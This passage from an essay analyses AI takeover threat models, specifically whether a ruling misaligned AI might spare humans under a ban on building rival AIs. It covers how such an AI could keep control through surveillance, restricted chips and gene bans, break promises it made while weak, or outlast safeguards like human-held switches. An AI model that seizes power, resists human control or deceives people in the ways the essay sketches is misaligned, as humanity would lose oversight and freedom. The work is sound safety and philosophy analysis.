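Greenblatt estimates that the takeover itself adds about another 5% chance of extinction. This includes cases where the AIs kill people because they still feel slightly threatened, which is the danger Soares describes, so Greenblatt must think that fear of human rivals would seldom lead an AI to kill everyone. The remaining 4% or so comes from AIs that actively want people dead, perhaps because of something they learned about humans in training.

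If Greenblatt is right that there is a 30% chance of a motive worth more than a thousandth, a ruling AI could plausibly accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of a breakout, which is a much easier standard for its guards to meet. But the reader who put the chance of any motive at all at no more than 10 to 15% gave only a 1% chance that the AI would care because of its training. He put another 1% on a bargain with humans who had succeeded in aligning AI in other branches of the universe, and 5 to 10% on the AI sparing people to trade with aliens. An AI with that last motive might keep people only as goods to sell, and storing scans of their brains could be enough to satisfy it.

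These numbers are uncertain. One commenter under Soares's post first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people if it took over, and later lowered this to about 20%.

A critic of Greenblatt's notes, replying on LessWrong, expects more extreme outcomes, with either few deaths or near-total extinction. He doubts that industry would kill billions while people stood by. If the oceans were about to boil, people would fight desperately, and they would either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also points out that hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, after which deaths can rise very suddenly. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share.

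The point about resistance is persuasive and favours a selective ban over careless industrial expansion, because people who were comfortable and safe would have much less reason to start a war they were likely to lose. The airliner comparison is weaker, since a superintelligence, unlike a crashing plane, chooses what it does.

The critic gives superintelligence a 29% chance of killing everyone or leaving only a tiny remnant in a kind of zoo, an 8% chance of killing between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance of killing fewer than 1%. From this he concludes that about 89% of people would die if an AI took over. That figure follows if takeovers happen only in the first two cases and about half of people die in the second. The calculation omits takeovers that kill almost nobody, as one by an AI that imposed a selective ban might. If a third of the 63% were takeovers of this kind, expected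 deaths after a takeover would fall to about 57%, close to Greenblatt's estimate.

His last objection, which is harder to answer with arithmetic, is that a rogue superintelligence may not be rational enough to weigh the value of people against a month's delay. When today's AIs defy people, he says, they have usually slipped into something like a delusion or a malicious persona, and a superintelligence might do the same. An AI in that state could kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed the AI itself, and even if its guards were reliable and needed few resources.

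## How long the ban could hold

An AI that decided to spare people would have to keep sparing them and enforcing the ban year after year. The ban could end if people escaped the AI's control, if the ruling AI or its successors changed their minds, or if another AI disrupted the arrangement. A ban that seems secure for a century could still be very unlikely to last a million years.

### Enough time for a breakout

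In the forum exchange about drone police, the doubter finally said he wasn't sure the drones could contain people for 10³⁶ years, the figure he remembered for how long life could last in this universe. That seemed long enough for somebody like Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who found deep results with little formal training, to work out in his head how to program an AGI. He could then tell others, who might find somewhere to run it that the drones weren't watching. People might also have "super-babies", children engineered to be far cleverer than their parents. The AI might keep people only as long as the sun lasts, about 5 × 10⁹ years, but the doubter thought this would lose about as much value as extinction.

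If the yearly chance of a breakout stays constant, it must be tiny for the ban to last. With a small yearly chance r, the ban survives T years with probability e^(−rT), so a 99% chance of survival requires rT to be about 0.01. Over 1,000 years, this allows a yearly chance of about 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000. Over the sun's 5 × 10⁹ years, it allows only 2 × 10⁻¹², or one in 500 billion. Even 99% would not be enough for an AI that valued people at a billionth of its resources. It could accept a total risk of about 1 in 1.8 billion, or a yearly chance near 10⁻¹⁹ over the life of the sun.

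Ramanujan's successor would need a machine as well as a brilliant idea to break out, though. If training a dangerous AI takes at least the 10²⁴ operations that a human brain may do while growing up, eight billion people doing one operation a second by hand would need about four million years. A ruling AI that knew the true minimum for training one could have kept every known machine below it, but he might still build a machine that the AI didn't recognise as a computer, perhaps out of living cells.

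The possibility that people will have cleverer children is harder to dismiss, because people clever enough to outwit the ban's enforcers might not need a rival AI. To prevent this, the AI would have to extend the ban from computers to changes to human genes. Over millions of years, it would also have to deal with natural evolution, since a mammal species typically lasts only about a million years.

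### Why the risk might fall

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that r is constant. A ruling AI would learn from every attempt it caught, and its lead over people would probably grow. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how short-term power could become permanent, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, then use those to secure another forty, and so on.

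The table compares three bans that all begin with a breakout risk of one in 10,000 a year.

| How the yearly risk changes | Chance of surviving 200 years | 1,000 years | 5 × 10⁹ years |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 98% | 90% | Practically zero |
| It falls to a half after 50 years, a third after 100, a quarter after 150, and so on | 99.2% | 98.5% | 91% |
| It halves every 50 years | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

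In the last row, the risks of all future years add up to only about 0.7%, so the ban would probably last forever. Nearly all of that risk falls in the first few centuries. A breakout is therefore not guaranteed given enough time, as the doubter thinks it is, provided the risk keeps falling. If the risk levelled off at even one in a billion a year, the ban would almost certainly fail before the sun died.

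It could also rise as training methods improved, or as human science caught up with an AI nanny that had to stay near its starting level. The ruling AI can learn from failed attempts to break the ban, but the first successful attempt may leave it no chance to use what it learns.

The best reason to expect the risk to approach zero is technological maturity, MacAskill's term for the point at which a civilization has made essentially every discovery it could. A ruling AI that got there first would already know every way to build a computer, so no human invention would be new to it. It could still fail through carelessness or a flaw in its own software.

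A superintelligence could also let people live as software with no direct access to the physical world, which one forum commenter suggests as a way to make humanity harmless. People could not build hidden hardware, but they might still find a flaw in the program that ran their world. Many people would also not count this as being left to prosper.

People could also escape the ban by leaving for space. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2023) suggest that a dominant institution run by AIs might need to control little beyond weapons of mass destruction, the growth of a comparable power, and unauthorized space travel in order to last. Those who escaped could found a civilization that eventually became a threat, although this would matter less once the institution had claimed everything within reach. The paper's main uncertainty is about hacking, because one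 flaw might do worldwide damage where power is so centralized.

### A ruler that does not die

Human tyrannies have usually been short. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China became much freer after Mao. The economist Bryan Caplan's book chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008) considers whether this was luck. In extracts he published on Econlib (2005), he argues that a totalitarian regime lasts only if it can choose successors who still believe in it. While freer countries exist, it must either expose them to demoralizing outside influences or fall behind its rivals. He therefore fears any technology that solves the problem of succession, and any movement towards world government.

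A ruling AI would have both advantages, because it would not need an heir and nobody could compare life under the ban with life in a country without the ban.

Old age may matter less than Caplan thinks. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, such as coups and wars. But an AI that ran its own police and army would not depend on human officers, so a human coup would be much harder.

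On Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more. Clare (2024), in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, also considers such a regime unlikely. Both judgments factor in the difficulty of taking over the world, which a ruling AI would already have overcome, so we can infer little from them about how long its rule would last. A ban only on building advanced AI would also leave people much freer than Stalin did. But it would depend on two of the things Caplan worries about, a ruler who is never succeeded and a world with no country outside the ruler's control.

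### Copying a goal without mistakes

Lock-in is a state in which people can no longer change a set of institutions or goals from within. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI would make lock-in technically possible for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Its examples of goals that an institution could preserve include a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which is very close to a selective ban on advanced AI.

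The argument that the ban could last begins with accurate copying. People pass on their values imperfectly, and a written constitution doesn't record how its writers would have judged cases they never imagined. An AI could store a whole mind that understood the rule and could judge new cases. It could also correct damage to the stored data by keeping several copies and using the majority value for each bit. If each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in 10,000, and the majority of eleven about once in two billion. This requires the errors to be independent, so the AI would keep its copies too far apart for a single earthquake or meteor to reach them all.

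Even a perfectly stored AI has to learn about the world, and what it learns could shift its values if they are mixed up with its other habits of thought, as they seem to be in humans. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting up an unaltered copy of the original AI whenever there is a hard decision and asking it to judge. Several copies could hear the evidence in different orders and then compare their conclusions. MacAskill compares consulting the original AI to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

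An institution still worried about changing could refuse to consider disturbing arguments, or stop all progress in philosophy and technology. Stagnation would be bad for most purposes but would suit a ban. This is partly why the report's most confident claim is about stability for millions of years on Earth. It gives at least a 20% chance that a trillion-year society is feasible, and says that some sources of drift can't be ruled out.

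### Objections to lock-in

The obvious objection to a lasting ban is that almost everything people have tried to make permanent has changed. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. He thinks death, rebellion and foreign competition have kept societies changing, and that AI could remove all three. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a review of his earlier book, calls his claim that societies are flexible early and rigid later contentious. The roulette comparison shows only that constant change can stop. MacAskill still has to show that the causes of change he lists would disappear and that no new ones would replace them.

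Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but he considers lock-in a weak point in his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but it covers what would be feasible if people set out to create lock-in and had time to solve the alignment problem, not whether a misaligned AI that had seized power could build a stable institution.

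Such an AI might find it difficult to preserve its goals while improving itself, because nobody would have written them down and it might not fully understand them. To build a more capable successor that shared them, it would have to solve the alignment problem that its own developers had failed to solve. It could avoid this by never improving itself, and Finnveden and colleagues note that testing an AI's loyalty is much easier when the AI is no cleverer than its testers. But the risk of a breakout falls mainly because the ruling AI's lead grows. Improving itself would therefore make the AI more likely to change its mind, while not improving would make it more likely to lose its lead, unless it had already stopped human progress or reached technological maturity. This trade-off seems to me a more serious obstacle to a permanent ban than damaged data.

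### Whether the people would last as long as the ban

An unchanging goal protects people only if it includes their survival. Otherwise, a ruling AI might spare people only because it needed their factories or because an attempt to kill them might fail. As its own industry and weapons improved, the ban would become more secure, but the AI would also lose those reasons to spare people.

People would be safer if the AI valued them for their own sake. Its reason for sparing them would stay the same while a breakout became less likely each century, so it should become less tempted to kill them. The remaining danger is that the AI changes its mind, since it could reconsider sparing people every year and killing them would be irreversible. If there were a one-in-a-million chance each year that it turned against people, it would probably do so within a million years.

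The superintelligence could survive a disaster that killed the people living under its ban. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that an AI civilization could live through a supervolcano or an asteroid impact by using power sources that don't depend on the sun. People would still need food while dust blocked the sunlight, so the AI would have to care enough about them to prepare for such a disaster.

A ruling AI could also keep the ban without guards or killing, by gradually producing people with no wish to build a rival. MacAskill expects that rulers with advanced technology could choose the preferences of later generations, and that a dictator whose people were certain never to rebel would not need to watch them. Caplan had earlier described a cruder version, quoted in Bet On It's *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, in which a regime uses genetic tests to defend itself, since political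 orientation is partly inherited. People produced by the AI might be safe and happy for billions of years, but Soares could reasonably object that the AI had replaced humanity with something it found more convenient.

### When several AIs share power

Several AIs that agreed to enforce a ban would each have reasons to cheat. The occupiers of Germany and Japan relaxed their controls after World War II because each side wanted the defeated countries' help against the other. A superintelligence would have less use for human engineers, since it could design a new AI better than they could. But if the AIs inspected one another's machines, a human laboratory might be a good place to hide forbidden work. An AI that was losing power to the others could supply chips to people in a poorly monitored region and later claim that they had built the resulting AI on their own. It might also arm people to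 distract its opponents, who would then have to police them.

Competition could also make each AI less willing to spare people. In the early years, the AIs might have only the Earth's resources, and people would be using much of its land and electricity. An AI that turned farms into factories could outgrow one that didn't. Even an AI that preferred to spare people might then stop doing so, because it couldn't protect anyone if it lost to its competitors.

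A treaty could solve both problems if the AIs could make it binding. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that parties with different goals could jointly design an AI that embodied their compromise and give it the military power to enforce that compromise. MacAskill adds that each side would have to verify the loyalty of the other's AI police and army, perhaps by examining the numbers that make up those AIs. He expects this to become possible, but so far nobody can read an AI's intentions that way. If such a treaty worked, people might need only one of the AIs to care about them. That AI could ask for their protection as a term of the treaty, and the others would give up little by agreeing. It could also trade the term away later if the treaty allowed changes.

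The AIs might also leave each other alone because attacking is too difficult. MacAskill thinks this could be true between star systems, where a defender might hold its territory indefinitely. The balance of power would then be stable, and each AI would decide for itself what to do with any people under its control. But strong defences would also protect people who broke out and reached an unclaimed star, and the ruling AIs might never be able to remove them. The newcomers couldn't take anything from the AIs either, so a breakout would be much less dangerous and the AIs would have less reason for the ban.

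Alien civilizations are the only outside powers that a treaty on Earth could not cover. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that first contact is billions of years away, even on fairly generous assumptions about how common aliens are. Aliens therefore hardly matter to a ban meant to last a million years, though they could disrupt one meant to outlast the sun.

### Whether a promised end date means anything

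Goertzel's 200-year limit would make the ban much easier to maintain. If the risk of a breakout were a constant one in 20,000 a year, the ban would have a 99% chance of lasting that long. It is harder to explain why the ruling AI would then stop enforcing it.

According to MacAskill, rulers tend to stay because they can nearly always see a reason to hold power a little longer. Power helps them protect whatever they value, and leaving might let somebody worse take over. This would apply to a kind ruler as much as to a selfish one. In its last year, the AI nanny might calculate that another decade in power would save millions of lives from accidents that its successor could fail to prevent. If the end date were one goal among seven, the others could outweigh it. Goertzel's designers would have to make the end date a rule that the nanny never weighs against anything else. Exact copying would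 then help people, because it would preserve that rule as well as the nanny's power.

The designers could give a second AI the task of enforcing the date. That AI would need to be strong enough to remove the nanny, so it could become a dangerous ruler itself, and the two might also agree to share power. A switch held by humans would be an even weaker safeguard, since the nanny would control the robots that could take the switch away.

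*Nanny AI* also allows for a ban that ends not on a fixed date but when certain conditions are met, such as people learning to build a safe superintelligence. This avoids ending the ban too early or centuries too late, but the AI enforcing the ban would have to judge whether the conditions had been met, and so whether its own role should end. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests a better design, in which an institution resists every change except those that come through an approved route, such as a vote. A commissioned AI could hold a referendum on the ban every twenty years and protect that procedure instead of the ban itself. The voters would still depend on the AI for honest information.

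Promises from an AI that had seized power would be much less reliable. People could not punish it for breaking its word, and in the 200th year it would gain nothing from them by keeping it. The AI would be most likely to make the promise at the beginning, when it was weak and wanted people to stay calm, and people would have the least reason to believe it then. One forum commenter suggests that an AI might treat humans well to show its own future versions, or aliens, that it could be trusted. This is possible, but only if they would find out and care.

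An AI that ruled for its own safety might still lift the ban once it had spread so far that a rival posed little threat. Two hundred years is probably too soon. Even at nearly the speed of light, the AI could reach only about 100,000 stars in that time, so the solar system would still be about a hundred-thousandth of what it held. That is far more than an AI that valued people at a billionth of its holdings would risk. Such an AI's promise to lift the ban in 100,000 years, when it might hold most of the galaxy, would be more believable than a promise to lift it in 200.

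## What people would lose in freedom

A promise to lift the ban in 100,000 years would mean little to anyone alive when the AI made it. They would want to know how free they would be in the meantime, which depends on what freedom is.

A ruling AI might order a mathematician to stop studying how quickly computers can solve a certain kind of equation, without telling her why. Her proof would make AI training much cheaper, but she doesn't know this. She would keep her salary and her house, and she could work on anything else. The AI would have a sensible reason for its silence, because if it explained, she and anyone she talked to would know where to look for a better training method.

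### Freedom as being left alone

Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) describes "negative" freedom, which people have to the extent that nobody interferes with what they could otherwise do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* compares it to the number of doors open to a person. Berlin thought nobody could measure it exactly, because possibilities can't be counted like apples. He suggested considering how many possibilities a person has, how hard each is to realise, how much each matters to her plan of life, how far other people have deliberately opened or closed it, and how much her society values it.

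By this standard the ban might take very little from most people. A music teacher who never meant to build an AI can still do everything she had planned. Even if 80,000 people have the skills for advanced AI research, near the top of MIRI's range, that is only one person in 100,000. The mathematician loses only one possibility, but it may be the one she cared about most. She loses more because she doesn't know the reason, so she can't tell which neighbouring problems are safe and will probably avoid them too.

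Berlin also thought that people could have a lot of this freedom without governing themselves. He imagined a liberal-minded despot who left his subjects alone, and suggested that original thinkers and minorities may have felt less pressure in Frederick the Great's Prussia than in many democracies. A ruling AI that forbade only the building of advanced AI might therefore leave people freer, in this sense, than many human governments do now. A journalist in a dictatorship might gain freedom if the AI also restrained the local secret police, although an AI whose only aim was to prevent rivals would have no reason to do so.

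All this assumes the ban stays narrow. If training methods kept improving, the superintelligence might eventually have to control home computers, and then the ban would interfere with nearly everyone.

Berlin counted only interference by human beings as a loss of freedom, so his definition, read literally, doesn't cover a ban that an AI imposes for its own safety. He didn't consider a man unfree because he can't jump more than ten feet into the air, but an AI that decides to stop the mathematician is not much like gravity. Berlin quotes Rousseau's remark that only ill will maddens us, not the nature of things, and a deliberate order from an AI would probably madden people too. If people had commissioned the AI, the definition would apply as written, because human beings would have arranged the interference.

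### Freedom as having no master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit thinks being left alone is not enough to make a person free. Prospect's *Book review Just Freedom by Philip Pettit* describes one of his examples, Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband denies her nothing but has enormous power over her, so Pettit doesn't consider her free. IEET's *Freedom* explains that Pettit also adapts Berlin's image of doors, requiring that the doors be open and that there be no doorkeeper.

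He calls this lack of freedom domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other could make. Power is arbitrary if its holder can use it without having to consider the interests and opinions of the people it affects. A government can tax its citizens without dominating them, provided they can challenge what it does.

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) applies this to superintelligence and concludes that people would be its pets, however kind it was. An AI that asked people what they wanted would still dominate them, because they could not overthrow it if it stopped listening. Sparrow thinks the same of an AI that was certain never to want to harm people, since it would still have the power to do so. He thinks people would be free only if the AI could not act against them, and doubts that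 anyone could build such an AI. He also expects that people would spend their lives trying to please the superintelligence, much as dogs and cats try to please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans because they would worry about how it would react.

The mathematician can't challenge a decision when she doesn't know the reason for it. If the AI reversed its decision, she would still be working only with its permission. The music teacher would be in the same position, even though the AI never interferes with her. On Pettit's account, then, everyone loses their freedom no matter how rarely the AI acts.

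Pettit allows that domination comes in degrees, depending on how easily somebody can interfere and in how many choices. But an AI strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban could interfere in almost anything, so narrowing the ban would hardly reduce its domination. Yet people would much prefer an AI that closed a few laboratories to one that ran their whole lives. Berlin's account explains this preference, which is a good reason not to judge the ban by domination alone.

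A ruling AI would dominate people even if it banned nothing. A ban would make this worse by stopping them from building anything that could check its power. Breaking the ban might not free them, however, because an AI strong enough to overthrow the first could dominate them too. Sparrow wants the world to condemn and prohibit work towards superintelligence, as it does work on chemical and biological weapons. His argument therefore counts only against having an AI enforce the prohibition.

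In *Freedom, AI and God*, Morgan Luck (2024) replies to Sparrow that domination may be acceptable if the ruler interferes only for the right reasons. Luck points out that Sparrow's argument applies equally to a perfectly good God, whom many people would like to exist. He also imagines a future in which people, corrupted by the technology a friendly AI has given them, decide to destroy every alien civilization that might threaten their luxuries. An AI that could never act against people's interests would fail to stop them. Luck would prefer an AI that could stop them, even though it would dominate them. He compares this domination to the power parents have over their children, which the children can't control, but he admits that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are.

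Luck's argument supports a commissioned ban better than an imposed one. If an AI nanny stopped the mathematician because her proof might get everyone killed, it would have the kind of reason he means. An AI that gave the same order only to stay in power would not. The mathematician has heard no reason, so she can't tell which AI she is dealing with. Luck also isn't confident that a friendly AI would be a suitable ruler. His argument involves a God who is good by definition, which no AI is.

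### Whom a rival AI would harm

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argues that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for her own good. A ban on building a rival AI seems easy to justify by this principle, because the AI might kill everybody. Even if a project had only one chance in a million of killing all 8 billion people, it would kill 8,000 on average. No sensible government would let a private group take that risk with other people's lives.

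An imposed ban is harder to justify by Mill's harm principle. A rival AI that reliably served people might harm nobody except the ruling AI. Mill was concerned with harm to people, and harm to an AI may matter only if it has feelings. Even if it does, an AI that took power by force is in a weak position to complain when people try to take it back. But people could still die in a war between the two AIs, and nobody could be sure in advance that the new one would be kind. Mill's principle might therefore support even a selfish AI's ban because it would protect people, even though the AI doesn't care about protecting them.

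The mathematician's proof would harm nobody until somebody used it to train an AI. Mill considered a similar problem with poisons. He thought the state could rightly ban them if people bought them only to commit murder, but because they also have innocent uses, he preferred to make sellers record who bought them and why. The equivalent here would be to let the mathematician publish and keep track of the chips. An AI with firm control of the chips would have little excuse for stopping her. It would have a better excuse if her method might let an ordinary home computer train a dangerous AI, because publishing would then be very close to causing the harm.

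Mill also warned that governments easily abuse the power to prevent crimes in advance, since almost any freedom could help somebody commit one. Goertzel would instruct an AI nanny to block threatening technologies, and an overcautious nanny could use that broad instruction to forbid a great deal of harmless work.

### The loss of inquiry

A ban on AI research would stop people from studying how machines learn, a subject that overlaps with statistics, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind. The superintelligence could tell them some of what they would have discovered, but its claims would be much harder for them to check.

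People would have the most trouble checking the case for the ban. To judge whether it was still necessary, they would need to know how dangerous a new AI would be and how little compute it would take to build one, but they would be forbidden to study those questions. After a few generations, there might be nobody outside the AI's control who was competent to say that the AI was wrong. People would believe in the danger because their teachers had, which is what Mill meant by a dead dogma.

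Mill also believed that originality needs freedom, but Berlin was not convinced. He cited James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian critic of Mill, who argued that love of truth and fierce individualism grow at least as often in strict communities, such as those of the Scottish Calvinists, as in tolerant ones. If Stephen is right, the ban need not make people timid or dull, and the rest of science might do well. But even bold and original people couldn't find out what the ban stopped them from investigating.

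The ban could also limit how people may change themselves. Goertzel would like to make several copies of himself, some staying roughly as he is now and others merging with immensely powerful AIs. The AI nanny he proposed would probably have to forbid the mergers while it ruled, because anyone who merged with a powerful AI might rival it. Most people have no such plans, but for those who do, this could be the greatest loss under the ban.

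### The loss of privacy

If the mathematician hadn't published anything, the AI would have to read her notes or listen to her conversations to know what she was working on. It would have to watch the music teacher too, at least a little, because it couldn't know in advance who would join a secret project. Nearly everyone would therefore lose some privacy, even though few people would miss doing AI research.

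Berlin believed that the developed sense of privacy was scarcely older than the Renaissance, but that its decline would mean the death of a whole moral outlook. Surveillance by a machine might do less damage than surveillance by people. The AI would not gossip about the teacher's love affairs, and if it ignored everything except forbidden work, it would not prevent her from doing anything else. She might still be less honest in her diary, and the AI would know how to put pressure on her if it ever wanted to.

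People would have no way to read the plans of an AI that could see into their homes. In the transparent society that David Brin predicts, they could also watch whoever was watching them.

An AI with good control of hardware could intrude much less on people's lives. If locked chips worked as their designers hope and nobody had any others, the AI could monitor computers instead of people. The less it could rely on the hardware, the more it would have to watch the owners. People might therefore have to give up some computing power to keep their privacy.

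### The loss of bargaining power

Governments and employers have to treat people tolerably well partly because they need them. *The benevolence of the butcher*, a forum post, argues that AI could end that need. Until now, machines have multiplied what workers produce, so the machines' owners have still needed workers. If AIs and robots could do every job, perhaps 10,000 owners could trade with each other and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. Strikes would be pointless because nobody would want the strikers' labour, and a revolt would fail because robot soldiers would not hesitate to shoot.

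Christiano replied that human labour would probably lose its economic value in the long run, but that states could own the machines or tax their owners, and voters would keep their formal power over the state. He didn't think American democracy survives mainly because workers receive about 60% of income. Owners also depend on others, because nearly everything they have is a legal title that they expect the police to enforce. Christiano accepted that the possibility of revolutions and coups has helped keep governments in check, and that an army of AIs would need stronger formal controls to make sure it worked for the voters.

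The post's author answered that institutions might survive for a while out of inertia, but would not be stable once the powerful had nothing to fear from everyone else. Another commenter noted that anyone plotting a coup today has to organise many people in secret, while one person in full control of an AI army could seize power without the police finding out beforehand. Christiano's view seems more convincing if voters gain secure control of the machines while they still matter as workers than if they wait until afterwards.

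Neither side was discussing an AI that ruled for itself, and the author assumed AIs that couldn't outwit humanity. If people built an AI to govern them, their votes would matter only as long as it obeyed them. Parliaments could keep meeting under an AI that had seized power, but they would decide only what the AI didn't care about.

The ability to build a rival AI might be the last thing people could bargain with, and the ban is meant to take it away. Building a rival would be very dangerous, because it might kill people too, but a dangerous capability can still win concessions, as North Korea's plutonium programme did in 1994. People would have the most power to demand good terms at the beginning, when a new ruling AI still needed their factories.

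### What humanity as a whole would lose

Nick Bostrom counts "permanent stagnation," in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, as a kind of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), has a related category in which civilization survives but can never escape a terrible form. Both care about what humanity could have become, so even a comfortable society might count as a disaster if it had lost nearly all of its potential.

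Permanent deindustrialization would be stagnation in Bostrom's sense. A selective ban might not be, because the ruling AI might reach technological maturity and share the results. People would then have the most advanced medicine and spacecraft possible but could never develop such things themselves. The selective ban fits Ord's category less well, since the music teacher's life isn't terrible. Ord could reply that it is terrible compared with what people might have achieved over millions of years.

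In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares wrote of humanity "shackled forever to a low tech level". Another commenter pointed out in reply that a small share of resources need not keep people at a low tech level. If the AI held a galaxy of a hundred billion stars and gave people a billionth of it, they would have a hundred stars. They could be extremely rich and have excellent technology, though the AI would have to police them around every star.

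Whether this would be a catastrophe depends on what people want from the future. A hundred stars out of a hundred billion would seem almost a total loss to someone who wants as many good lives as possible across the universe, but not to someone who wants her grandchildren to be safe and happy. The same commenter told Soares that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares guessed that they would change their minds if they thought about it properly.

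Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, thinks the most likely outcome is permanent disempowerment, in which people live on but never regain control of the wider future. He argues that if superintelligences care about humanity at all, they will probably give people a good place to live, because it would take a tiny part of their resources. But he thinks they won't value humanity's interests as highly as their own. He puts extinction at about 20%, a future in which humanity gets a large part of the universe at 2%, and one in which AIs warp human life against people's wishes at 1%. This leaves about 77% for disempowerment.

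These are guesses, and they rely on the AIs caring at least slightly about humanity. Nesov thinks this is plausible because developers train AIs on human language and then teach them to be helpful in conversation. One critic objected that even if the AIs preserved humanity, people would not get to choose what sort of existence they had.

If Nesov is right that humans were never likely to control the future, comparing a selective ban with a human-controlled future is misleading. Once a superintelligence is in power, a ban on building rival AIs may take away little that people would otherwise have had. But this is a poor argument for creating a ruling AI, because people who haven't yet built a superintelligence could still decide not to.

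### The case for accepting the ban

States already forbid private nuclear weapons, and hardly anyone feels oppressed by this. Most people would never try to build advanced AI, and a ban that kept them alive would preserve all their other freedoms, including those to publish, travel and worship. Isaiah Berlin quoted the saying "Freedom for the pike is death for the minnows" and accepted that some people's liberty must depend on restraining others.

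Goertzel makes a similar case by analogy with government. He hates bosses and bureaucracies, but suspects that without governments, gangs of armed thugs would impose something worse. He says people in the Stone Age managed without a government because they were few and had few dangerous technologies. He thinks more powerful technology now makes an AI nanny necessary in the same way.

These are good arguments for some kind of ban, but they don't show that an AI should be in charge of it. A democratic government that forbids private bombs has to answer to its voters, and it usually lets students learn nuclear physics. A ban could also hurt the many people who would never build an AI, because they might benefit from what others could do with it, just as everyone benefits from a free press though few people run a newspaper.

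The defence is also stronger when the ban is meant to protect people. A selfish AI's ban might save them from a rival that would have killed them, but it would also stop them from building one that might have set them free. Even where the ban is justified, Berlin would deny that it makes people freer overall just because they are safe and rich. He argued that people may be right to give up liberty for something else, but that this is still a loss of liberty. If the ban prevented a massacre, though, its defenders could fairly say that it had protected people's liberty as well as their lives.

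Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) describes what could happen if the ban grew. Robots told to serve people and guard them from harm gradually forbid everything risky, until people have nothing left to do. A selective ban avoids this by forbidding only one kind of danger. But Goertzel's nanny would also be mandated to abolish involuntary death, and if it applied that mandate too strictly, it might start by banning motorcycles and mountaineering.

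### Terms that would make the ban easier to accept

People would have less to complain about if they had actually consented to the ban, for example in a vote. Guesses by Goertzel's nanny about what most people would accept would not count as consent. Berlin warned against rulers who claim to know what people would choose if they were wiser and then treat that as their actual choice, which he called a "monstrous impersonation". The nanny would not have to go that far, but it could easily start to give its predictions more weight than people's protests.

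Even a fair vote would bind the minority who opposed the ban and everyone born later without their consent. Mill thought nobody could validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all later use of it. A vote for a permanent ban would give up much less, but it would also prevent people from reversing the decision, even if they later had good reasons to. Regular votes on whether to keep the ban would be fairer, provided the AI obeyed the result.

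Openness would help the mathematician straight away, because the AI could publish the general rule and tell her which neighbouring problems she was free to work on, without explaining the dangerous step in her proof. She would still lose one project, but she would no longer have to avoid a whole field. Under a hidden ruler like Tegmark's protector god, she would not know there was anyone to complain to.

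She could also have a right to appeal to a panel of mathematicians, who would hear the AI's reason in secret and decide whether it was good enough. British courts already do something similar in some national security cases, where a lawyer with security clearance sees evidence that the person concerned may not see. Pettit would care a great deal whether the panel could overrule the AI. Luck cites a definition on which power is arbitrary to the extent that rules don't reliably let the people under it control its use. If the AI had to obey the panel, its power over her would be much less arbitrary. Sparrow would presumably answer that a superintelligence could always find a way to ignore the panel.

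*The benevolence of the butcher* suggests a stronger safeguard, in which everyone holds a piece of the cryptographic key that the AI needs before it can act on an order. Thousands or millions of people together could block the AI from acting, but no single person could. The author isn't sure how to make this work or extend it beyond one country. Under a commissioned ban, people might use such keys to renew the AI's authority every few years. The keys would have to be built into the AI from the start, because people could hardly force them on a superintelligence that already ruled.

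An end date for the ban would mainly benefit humanity as a whole. If the AI kept its promise to let people resume AI research after 200 years, the ban would cause a long delay rather than permanent stagnation. The end date would help the mathematician only if the AI's medicine kept her alive long enough to finish her proof. It would also make Luck's comparison with parents fit better, since parents lose most of their power when their children grow up.

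An AI that had seized power could publish its rules without giving up much, and might do so just to avoid having to stop people who broke them by accident. It would be much less willing to accept a binding appeal or a vote on ending the ban, because either could force it to allow the research it had forbidden.
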